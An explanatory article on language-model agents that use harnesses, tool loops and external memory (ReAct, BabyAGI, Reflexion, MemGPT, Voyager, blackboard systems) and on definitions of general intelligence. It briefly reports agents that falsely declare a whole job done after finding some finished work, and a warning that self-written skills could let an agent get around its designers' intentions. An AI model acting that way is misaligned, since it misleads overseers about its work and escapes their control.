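# Language-model agents with external memory as a route to general intelligence

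## What these systems are and what general intelligence means here

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many steps. The language model is a neural network that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. An ordinary program, the harness, sends the model a text, carries out any action the reply calls for, such as running a command or opening a file, and sends back the result. Many harnesses also store text outside the model so that work can continue beyond a single exchange. The best-known agents write software: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some researchers expect this design to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match a human across the whole range of mental tasks, including learning new ones. Others think the design lacks something that no harness can add.

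### One call to a language model

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are often about the size of a short word, and replaces each with an integer from the model's vocabulary. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example "the cat sat on the", which becomes six integers beginning with 3086 and 9059. The network uses these integers to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The software draws one token according to those probabilities (here almost certainly "mat"), adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a paragraph or a working program. The starting text is called the prompt, and the process from prompt to finished reply is one call.

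Chatbots work in the same way. Their prompt is a transcript with each speaker's turn labeled, and the model continues it by writing the assistant's next turn. Many current models first generate text that works through the problem and then the reply, both in the same call.

The network's predictions about how a text continues depend on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Training runs through enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of weights so that the predictions improve. A call uses the weights without changing them. A developer could keep training a model while it is in use, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the ways an agent might learn. According to the paper, this is uncommon mainly because changing the weights costs more and takes longer than storing a piece of text. A provider also usually serves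 the same weights to many customers, so a change for one would affect the others.

That leaves the prompt as the only way to tell a working model anything new, and the prompt has a maximum size. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that model, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, which is the length of several long novels. But a model may not make good use of everything in a large window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall fall as it fills up, an effect engineers call context rot.

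When a call ends, the model keeps nothing of it. The weights are what they were before, and the next call starts from whatever text the next prompt contains. Computer scientists call such a system stateless. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it stores the transcript and sends the whole of it again with every new message. Willison's example is a user who asks for a function that downloads a file and then writes "use the requests library instead". The second message makes sense to the model only because the first one, and the code that answered it, travel along with it. (Providers do save some intermediate calculations for prompts that begin alike. This lowers the price of a call without giving the model any extra information.)

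### The harness, the loop and the external memory

A model on its own can write "open the file dates.py", but it needs a harness to open the file. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes a coding harness as the software scaffold around a model, and harnesses are also commonly called scaffolds.

The harness starts the prompt with a list of its tools, which are functions it can run, and the exact format the model should use to request one. Willison's toy version has a single tool that looks up the weather. If the model's reply contains a correctly formatted request with the name of a city, the harness extracts it, runs the function, adds the result ("61°, Partly cloudy") to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The model can then answer a question about the weather in San Francisco. Real coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools run any command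 or program the model writes.

This repeated cycle of prompting, acting and feeding back the result is called the loop. Bolin describes the loop in Codex as continuing until the model replies with only a message for the user and no tool request, which may happen after hundreds of tool requests. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison writes, "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He thinks a basic version takes a few dozen lines of code, and a good one takes much more work.

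Each pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, so a long task eventually fills the context window. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Another is external memory, which is any store outside the weights and the context window that the harness or the model can read and write, such as a database, a log of events or a folder of plain text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* uses a folder of files. The model outputs a request to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the developer's application carries it out. Anthropic's software also adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to look in the memory folder before doing anything else, record progress there, and assume it will be interrupted, because "your context window might be reset at any moment".

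However large the store grows, a note in it affects the model only when it is put into a prompt. Choosing which notes to put there is called retrieval. The store can survive even if everything else is lost. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a log outside the harness records every event. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last entry.

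### A failing test in three cycles

Suppose test_invoice_date, an automated test in a shop's billing software, starts to fail, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The harness keeps one notes file and copies it into the first prompt of every session. After the second cycle the server restarts and the transcript is lost.

| Cycle | Prompt | Output | Notes file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
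| 1 | Instructions and list of tools. Task: find out why test_invoice_date fails. Notes: none. | A request to run the test. | Empty |
| 2 | Everything from cycle 1, then the request and its result: expected 1 March, got 28 February; the value came from to_local() in dates.py. | A request to save a note. | "Test gives a date one day early. Value comes from to_local() in dates.py. Suspect time zones. Next: read that function." |
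| 3 | Instructions and list of tools. Task: find out why test_invoice_date fails. Notes: the text saved in cycle 2. | A request to open dates.py at to_local(). | Unchanged |

Only the note in the prompt connects the third cycle to the first two, since the model's weights stay the same. With the note, the agent goes straight to the suspect function. If the notes file had been empty, the third prompt would have matched the first word for word, and the agent would most likely have run the test again.

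The note also has much less detail than what it replaces. It records a suspicion about time zones but not the two dates that prompted it. If the suspicion is wrong, the third call has little in its prompt to show that unless the agent repeats the test. Anthropic's recommended pattern for long software projects partly addresses this problem. The first session sets up a progress log and a checklist of features. Later sessions read both before starting and tick off a feature only after testing it end to end.

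### From BabyAGI to agents that run for days

Agents of this kind first drew wide attention in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who was not a professional programmer, shared a "task-driven autonomous agent" on 28 March, and two days later Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT. Nakajima's pared-down version, *BabyAGI*, was a 140-line script that stored the results of its tasks in a database. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that it was "definitely not AGI". The first version did not carry out the actions it proposed. The most immediate danger of programs like it was that an endless loop would run up a large bill.

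The agents of 2025 and 2026 have the same basic loop but do far more with it. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. That November, it reported that one of its coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, compacting its history whenever the window was nearly full. Long runs were still unreliable. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's engineers on the central difficulty, that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Their agents tended to attempt too much at once and run out of context halfway, or to find some finished work and declare the whole job done. By June 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Fable 5, could stay focused across millions of tokens and use its own notes to improve its work. The model's window holds one million tokens, so such runs need a way to carry information beyond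 it. AWS's product page, *Claude Fable 5*, advertises autonomous work on tasks that last several days. These are sellers' descriptions, but they give a fair idea of how much ambitions have grown since BabyAGI.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether any of this could count as general intelligence depends on what the term means, and two current definitions differ. One comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine intelligence. Its 2026 report on a new model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

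The definition is about learning and deliberately gives no credit for existing skill. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains why, drawing on a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. A developer can raise a system's skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so high skill may reveal little about the system's ability to generalise. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how hard the generalisation was. ARC Prize's latest test applies this idea using unfamiliar games without instructions. It counts the actions a player takes to complete each level and compares that number with the median for people who completed the level.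 GPT-6 Astra has now come very close to a top score, but ARC Prize does not consider even a top score proof of AGI.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test results. They take ten abilities from it: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score. They leave out physical skills and do not try to predict economic effects. Their standard is one educated person, which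 is well below the combined expertise of all educated people.

The two definitions differ most on knowledge. A system that had absorbed every textbook but could learn nothing further would still earn a good part of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but ARC Prize would not consider it generally intelligent. A quick learner that had never studied history or calculus could meet ARC Prize's definition, but would lose points on the first score until it was taught those subjects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on the educated adult does not state whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. For agents, it is also unclear whether one is grading the model alone or the model together with its harness and notes.

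Memory matters under both definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term storage directly, with tasks that include recalling the gist of a story, carrying out a learned procedure when given its name, and applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. ARC Prize's definition has no separate item for memory, but an agent that forgets what it learned must explore again, and every repeated action lowers its efficiency.

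A bare language model falls short of both standards in some obvious ways: it cannot act, it stops after one reply, and it loses whatever it worked out during a call unless something else saves the text. A loop lets it act and continue, and an external memory keeps a written record beyond the context window. Abilities that people seem to gain by changing themselves, such as the judgement that comes from years in a trade, are harder cases. The question is which abilities needed for general intelligence a bare model lacks, and whether a loop and a memory can supply them.

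## How the loop runs and how memory is written and read

Agent designs differ in what they store, when they read it back and how they choose the next action. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for these choices in a framework called CoALA, which describes an agent in terms of its memories, actions and decision procedure.

CoALA distinguishes four kinds of memory, whose names come from psychology by way of older AI programs such as Soar. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the present step, including the task, the latest results and any recent reasoning. The harness builds each prompt from working memory. Episodic memory records events, such as "the invoice test failed this morning". Semantic memory records facts, such as "this shop stores all its dates in London time". Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things, held in the model's weights, the harness's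 code and any programs the agent has written for itself. An agent can start with no episodes and no facts, but its designer has to supply some procedural memory because the agent cannot act without it.

Some actions reach outside the agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Three others are internal. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses a model call to add new text to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Learning in this broad sense includes saving a one-line note. The decision procedure proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. In most agents from 2022 and 2023, the model proposed a single action and the harness ran it, with no evaluation or selection step.

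### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its familiar form. At step t, the agent's context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) contains the observations and actions so far. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from a fixed set A, such as the commands of a game. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. Text chosen from L is called a "thought". It is added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and the model's next output depends on it. A thought doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation.

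The question-answering experiments used Google's PaLM. Its prompt contained a few example transcripts written by people, then a question. The model could use three commands: search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. It might use a thought to split the question into parts, pick a date out of a page or suggest a different search.

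On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct got 60.9% right. The same model got 58.9% with actions but no thoughts, and 56.3% with reasoning but no Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on at least two Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA transcripts and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a characteristic one in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

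It is less clear that the thoughts caused ReAct's successes. *ReAct* also reported large gains in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed performance there to example transcripts that closely resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions, and found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This weakens the case that writing thoughts made the model better at planning, but not the case for the loop, because an agent has to receive the results of its actions somehow.

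ReAct has no long-term memory. When an attempt ends, the transcript goes with it.

### A queue of tasks

BabyAGI added a plan that persists from one call to the next. The script keeps an objective, an ordered queue of tasks and a database of past results. In each cycle it takes the task at the front of the queue and uses three prompts in turn:

- The execution prompt contains the objective, the task and the stored results most similar to it. The model writes a result, and the script saves it in the database.
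- The task-creation prompt contains the objective, the new result and the tasks still waiting. The model writes further tasks.
- The prioritisation prompt contains the objective and the whole list of tasks. The model returns the list in a new order.

Suppose the objective is to open a bakery and the first task is to find out what ovens cost. The first version of BabyAGI could not look anything up, so the model would write plausible prices. The script would save them and include them in later execution prompts as established results. The task-creation call might add three tasks about ovens for the one just finished, so the queue can grow faster than the agent works through it. The original script also has no test for whether it has reached the objective.

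Even so, Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in their April 2026 review *Externalization in LLM Agents*, credit BabyAGI and Auto-GPT with showing that a very simple harness could sustain behaviour that no single prompt could.

### Trying again with a written critique

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that fails a task starts it again with a written critique of the failed attempt. An "actor", which can be a ReAct agent, makes each attempt, and an "evaluator" marks it. The evaluator can be another model call, a comparison with the known answer, a set of software tests or a simple rule. One rule for ALFWorld ended an attempt when the agent repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. After a failure, a separate model call uses the transcript, the mark and any earlier critiques to write a new critique. The harness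 adds this to the next prompt, keeping only the last one to three critiques so that they fit in the context window.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. The critique was that the agent should have looked for the lamp first, and it included the lamp's location on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug first, as before, and switched on the lamp. The critique seems to have helped by providing the lamp's location, not by correcting the order of the search.

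The agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials with critiques, but stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial with plain restarts.

How well Reflexion works depends on its evaluator. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, only 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the share of correct solutions from 80% to 91%. On another set, MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the share of correct solutions fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests on 50 hard Rust problems. The model then did worse with critiques (52%) than with a single attempt and no critiques (60%), because it could not detect when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With both tests and critiques, it reached 68%.

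Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store. The experimenters stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its critiques weren't helping. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that require very varied exploration. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combines ReAct with a store of at most three critiques, dropping the oldest first.

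### Scoring memories

Three critiques fit easily into a prompt, but months of experience do not. *Generative Agents* (2023) tackled this problem in a simulated village where language models controlled the inhabitants. Each character had a "memory stream", a list of short sentences about what it had perceived, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before a character acted, the harness scored every memory against the current situation and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

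score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is first saved. For example, tidying a room got 2 and asking someone on a date got 8. Relevance measures how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine near 1 means the texts are closely related.

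The three quantities have different ranges, so the harness rescales each to between 0 and 1 by computing (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) across all the memories. In the village, each weight α was 1.

Suppose a florist has three memories, and her neighbour Tom asks to borrow her van. Each cell below gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
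|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister is getting married" | 48 | 0.786 → 0.67 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.20 | 1.87 |
| "Tom brought the van back with a dented door" | 200 | 0.367 → 0.00 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.75 |
| "I swept the shop floor" | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will include the wedding instead of the dented door when the florist lends Tom the van. Doubling the weight on relevance would fix this case, because the dented door would then score 2.75 and the wedding 2.07. But the same change could exclude an urgent memory whose wording has little in common with the question. The model also rates importance when an event happens, so the rating can't reflect what turns out to matter later.

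In the village, the harness also had the model draw general conclusions from a character's memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness gave the model the character's 100 latest memories and asked which three questions they could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question, asked the model for insights that cited their evidence, and saved those insights in the same stream. For example, when a student called Klaus was asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, the model picked the neighbour he passed most often if it had only raw observations, but a fellow researcher if it had insights about his love of research.

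Later simulations have kept the basic method. *GATSim* (2025), which models city travel, adds matching by keyword and by place and time. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses weighted retrieval, with importance scores from a language model.

### Moving text in and out of the context window

In the village, a fixed formula chose the memories, but in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) the model chooses them. The design is based on virtual memory, which operating systems use to make a computer seem to have more fast memory than it does by moving data to and from the disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and two databases serve as the disk.

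The prompt has three sections. Fixed instructions describe the memory system and its commands. A small block of notes, which the model can edit, holds key facts about the user and the agent's role. The third section is a running history of messages. Outside the prompt, one database stores every message word for word, and another stores documents and anything else the model saves.

When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save information it will need later. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of old messages, perhaps half a window's worth. It then has the model write a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages, and puts this summary at the start of the history. The original messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them. The model can also request another call immediately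 after a search, so that it can read several pages of results before replying to the user.

Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 93% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The researchers deliberately asked about specific details, which summaries leave out.

An agent that has to search its own memory can fail by searching too little. When searching a large collection of documents, MemGPT often stopped paging through the results before it reached the right document. In another test, each lookup gave the key for the next. GPT-4 followed these chains to the end, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 began to fail at two links because they made too few lookups. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure called "memory blindness",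 in which the prompt may contain no sign that an archived fact exists, so the agent has no reason to search for it.

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, July 2026) shows that an agent can fail to retrieve facts it has stored. It tested four GPT-5-class models on a six-turn task, using a context window too small to keep five facts they would need at the end. The models recalled none of the facts without an external store and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one, depending on the model. Every missing fact was in the store. The agents had saved notes throughout the task but searched them only once, and duplicates took up some of the eight results. When the harness blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. Telling the models to repeat all the facts in every reply worked just as well, but in a longer version of the task it used more tokens than the store by the 25th turn.

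MemGPT has since become a platform called Letta. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists several later systems that also take their memory management from operating systems.

### Saving programs that work

An agent's memory can also hold skills. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves its skills as programs. In separate calls, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The prompt for writing the program includes the five most relevant saved programs. The harness runs the program and feeds back any error messages, along with reports from the game, such as that the agent needs two more planks. In another call, GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests how to complete it.

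The agent saves a program only after checking that it works. GPT-3.5 writes a description of what the program does, and the harness uses the description's embedding to find the program later. New programs can call old ones, so a program for fighting zombies can use an earlier one for making a sword. If a program still doesn't work after four rounds of rewriting, the agent moves on to a different task.

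The library mattered most for harder goals. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and a version without the library never did. The library made little difference for stone tools. Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager solved each of them in about 20 rounds of prompting. AutoGPT solved none of the four on its own, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once. A skill saved as a program can therefore pass from one agent to another without changing the weights.

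Voyager received the state of the game as text and acted through ready-made commands, so it never had to interpret the screen or control individual movements. Its check was another model call. If that call approved a faulty program, Voyager would retrieve it for similar tasks and could build new skills on it. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than saving facts or episodes, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions.

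### Note files, summaries and dropped text

Most coding agents use ordinary files as a simpler memory store. The model reads and edits them with the same tools it uses for code, people can inspect them, and several agents can share them. Agents commonly save a few notes for the next session. Zhou and colleagues describe a system called InfiAgent that uses files more thoroughly, as the only authoritative record of the task. The agent writes its plans, intermediate results and tool outputs to files as it works. At each step, the prompt contains a snapshot of the workspace and the last few actions instead of a long transcript.

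Files go out of date. A note that the test suite passes may be false an hour later, and nothing in the file shows that. The agent can only find out by running the tests again.

If the transcript grows too long, a harness can drop the oldest text or compact it into a summary. Dropping text needs no extra model call and leaves the rest unchanged. But the oldest text often includes the user's original request, so a harness has to protect that part, as MemGPT does with its fixed instructions. Compaction can keep a trace of everything, but it needs another call, and the model has to predict what will matter later. When the window fills again, the model summarises its own summary, which may lose details that the first summary kept.

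For the failing invoice test, dropping the oldest text would remove the first test run completely. A summary would probably keep the fact that the date was a day early but might lose the two dates, as the agent's note did.

Experiments have found both kinds of loss. When Packer and colleagues shortened documents to fit more of them into the window, accuracy fell because the cuts were more likely to remove the passage that mattered. In the simulated village, a summary of everything a café owner called Isabella had done produced a bland answer about her passions that mentioned events, projects and cleanliness. Retrieving a few relevant memories produced a more specific answer about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

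### The prompt as data

Some tasks need almost every detail of a very long text, so a summary is not enough. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the text out of the context window. The harness stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to examine the input, and this code can call a language model on any part of it. After each run, the harness adds only the start and the length of any printed output to the model's history. When the code puts an answer in a variable called Final, the harness returns that answer to the user.

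Suppose the input is 5,000 customer letters and the question is how many complain about late delivery. The model can write a short loop that puts the question to a fresh model call for each letter and counts the yeses, so the main model receives only the total. An ordinary agent may also be able to call other models, but its main model usually has to write out every request itself, which is impractical for thousands of letters. Storing the answer in a variable also allows it to be longer than the context window.

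Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls its code made. They compared it with GPT-5 alone, a compaction agent, and OpenCode, a coding agent that received the input as a file. One test asked about collections of documents of 6 to 11 million tokens, far beyond GPT-5's window of 272,000. Another, OOLONG-Pairs, asked about pairs of entries in a text of only 32,000 tokens.

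| Method | Long document collections | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no further model calls | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 failed on the pairs task even though the text fit easily in its context window, so the difficulty was the amount of processing, not the length. Compaction did not help, since a summary cannot preserve every pair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because the experimenters saved money by using the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries. On the long collections, putting the input in a file worked slightly better than the recursive method. The recursive method's clear advantage was on the pairs task, and much of that advantage remained even when the code could not call a model.

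More levels of recursion did not always help. Allowing three levels raised the score on pairs to 76 but lowered the score on software questions to 58, from 66 with two levels. The method also needs a model good at writing this sort of code. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, performed poorly until the researchers trained it on 1,000 examples.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design in which the model opens a separate context for part of a problem, solves it there and returns only the answer. This keeps the main context short but leaves out the working the model would need to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

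### What the agents of 2026 kept

The table classifies these designs in CoALA's terms. The rows for ReAct, Generative Agents and Voyager use Sumers and colleagues' own classifications, and the other rows apply the definitions from their paper.

| Design | Long-term memory it writes | Internal actions | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | Reasoning | The model proposes one action |
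| BabyAGI | Episodic: past results | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | The script takes the first task in a queue that the model reorders |
| Reflexion | Episodic and semantic: critiques | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | The model proposes one action; a failed attempt starts again |
| Generative Agents | Episodic and semantic: events and insights | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | The model plans the day, then adjusts the plan |
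| MemGPT | Episodic and semantic: messages and facts | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | The model proposes one command |
| Voyager | Procedural: programs | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | The model proposes a program, then checks the result |
| Recursive Language Models | None; variables last for one task | Reasoning | The model proposes a program |

Current agents combine parts of several rows. In their April 2026 review, Zhou and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code have very similar structures, though they were developed separately. Both run a loop of reasoning, action and observation like ReAct's. Production harnesses now limit the number of steps, the running time and the cost, which BabyAGI did not. The checklists that coding agents keep in files are descended from BabyAGI's queue.

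The most common form of memory keeps recent work in the context window and puts older material in a store for retrieval, as Generative Agents and MemGPT did. Harnesses also summarise earlier history and remove text that is no longer relevant to the task. Voyager's library has become the skill file, a set of written instructions for a type of job, sometimes with programs attached. To save space, the harness first puts only each skill's name and a short description in the prompt, then loads the full instructions when a task needs them.

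In 2023, Sumers and colleagues noted that agents mostly added to their memories and that researchers had paid little attention to correcting or deleting entries. They also knew of no agent that learned better ways to retrieve. Newer systems have begun to address these gaps. The 2026 review describes systems such as Mem0, which has explicit operations for merging and forgetting memories, and MemRL, which adjusts its retrieval according to how well earlier choices worked.

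Larger stores have not solved the old problems. Zhou and colleagues list memories that are out of date, too general to act on, so detailed that they obscure the point, or false. They argue that retrieval quality matters more than the store's size, because a small, well-organised memory can help an agent more than a vast one that returns the wrong memories.

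## Several agents sharing one memory

Each memory described so far serves a single agent. A shared memory lets several agents work on one problem and use each other's findings. AI researchers tried this in the 1970s for speech understanding.

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Hearsay-II, developed at Carnegie-Mellon University between 1973 and 1976, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe speech as uncertain at every level. A stretch of sound may fit several syllables, and a syllable may fit many words. Grammar can resolve some of this ambiguity, and the sound can rule out many sentences that grammar allows.

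The system's shared store, the blackboard, had separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis that a certain unit, such as the word "any", occurred between two points in the recording, with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Thirteen specialised programs, the knowledge sources, read and wrote these hypotheses. Each program had an action and a condition describing the hypotheses it could work on. The programs never called one another. When a new hypothesis met a program's condition, the program's action joined a queue, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting action looked most useful, given the ratings and lengths of the hypotheses involved.

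The table follows the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say.

| Steps | What the programs did | New hypotheses, with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Divided the sound into segments, grouped these into syllables and looked up matching words | 90 words, including "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" |
| 6–10 | Joined neighbouring words that the grammar allows | "are" (97), "and Feldman" (90), "eight" (85), "Shaw and Marvin" (75) |
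| 11–13 | Extended "are" to the right | "are Reddy" (91), "are any" (86) |
| 14–16 | Extended "and Feldman" to the left | "Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |
| 17–24 | Extended that phrase further left | "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (84), "about Feigenbaum and Feldman" (83) and others |
| 25 | Joined the two ends | "are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |

To extend "are", one program listed the 292 words that could follow it, and another compared them with the recording and rejected 277. The best match was "Reddy", which was wrong. The scheduler then moved to the other end of the sentence, where the phrases looked nearly as good. When the programs working from that end reached "any", the earlier attempt to extend "are" had already put that word on the blackboard. The program that joins phrases found "are any" there too and completed the sentence in one step.

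In one experiment, letting the scheduler choose the next action cut the word-for-word error rate to 29%, from 48% when every program ran in turn, and took less than half the processing time. But the scheduler needed good ratings to choose well. Among single words, the correct one ranked about fourth or fifth on average against some 20 rivals, and following the ratings at that level made results worse. The final version therefore ran its early steps in a fixed order and let the scheduler choose freely only once it had sequences of words.

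Hearsay-II was also slower and less accurate than HARPY, a simpler system from the same university that compiled its knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into a single network and searched that. On the same test sentences, HARPY got the meaning wrong 5% of the time, against 9% for Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues concluded that a blackboard is worth the overhead when nobody knows a good fixed procedure for the problem. They also found that the knowledge sources needed private working memory. Attempts to put all their intermediate steps on the blackboard failed or made the system intolerably slow.

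### Global workspace theory and LIDA

Hearsay-II's blackboard could hold dozens of rival hypotheses at once. The shared space is much smaller in global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and outside awareness. They compete to get their contents into the workspace. The winning contents become available to all the processes, and the theory equates this availability with being conscious.

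LIDA, a cognitive architecture from Stan Franklin and colleagues, turns the theory into a program. Small processes called codelets form coalitions around pieces of content. The coalitions compete for the workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the winner to its memory and action processes (Fan and Lan, 2026, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*). The results of a broadcast also affect what content enters the workspace later. Suppose a kitchen robot built this way hears a song on the radio and detects smoke. If the smoke wins, one process can recall where the fire blanket is while another turns off the hob, although neither was looking for smoke.

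Both designs do more than pass messages. In a message channel, a sender picks a recipient, and the message has served its purpose once it is read. A blackboard holds the current state of the solution, so any program can build on an entry or revise it long after it was written, and the contents determine which programs can run next. A global workspace requires selecting what all the processes attend to. Hearsay-II selects among actions because processing time is scarce, while LIDA selects among contents because its workspace is small. A group chat between language models has neither kind of selection unless someone adds it.

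Some language-model systems use parts of these designs. Fan and Lan reviewed about fifty such systems and found none that had a limited workspace, broadcast its contents, and learned what to let into it.

### A board where agents volunteer

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, applied the blackboard to a common problem in data analysis, finding an answer in a large, badly organised collection of files. A language model first groups the files by name. Each group gets its own agent, which reads some or all of its files in advance and works out how to load and process them. Another agent can search the web.

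A main agent then works on the question in a ReAct loop of at most ten actions. When it needs data, it posts a request on the blackboard without naming a recipient. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified all the files the question required.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, software retrieved the five files whose embeddings best matched the question. In the other, the main agent had the same helpers but assigned tasks to them by name. The scores are percentages averaged over three benchmarks.

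| Model | Five retrieved files | Assigned tasks | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

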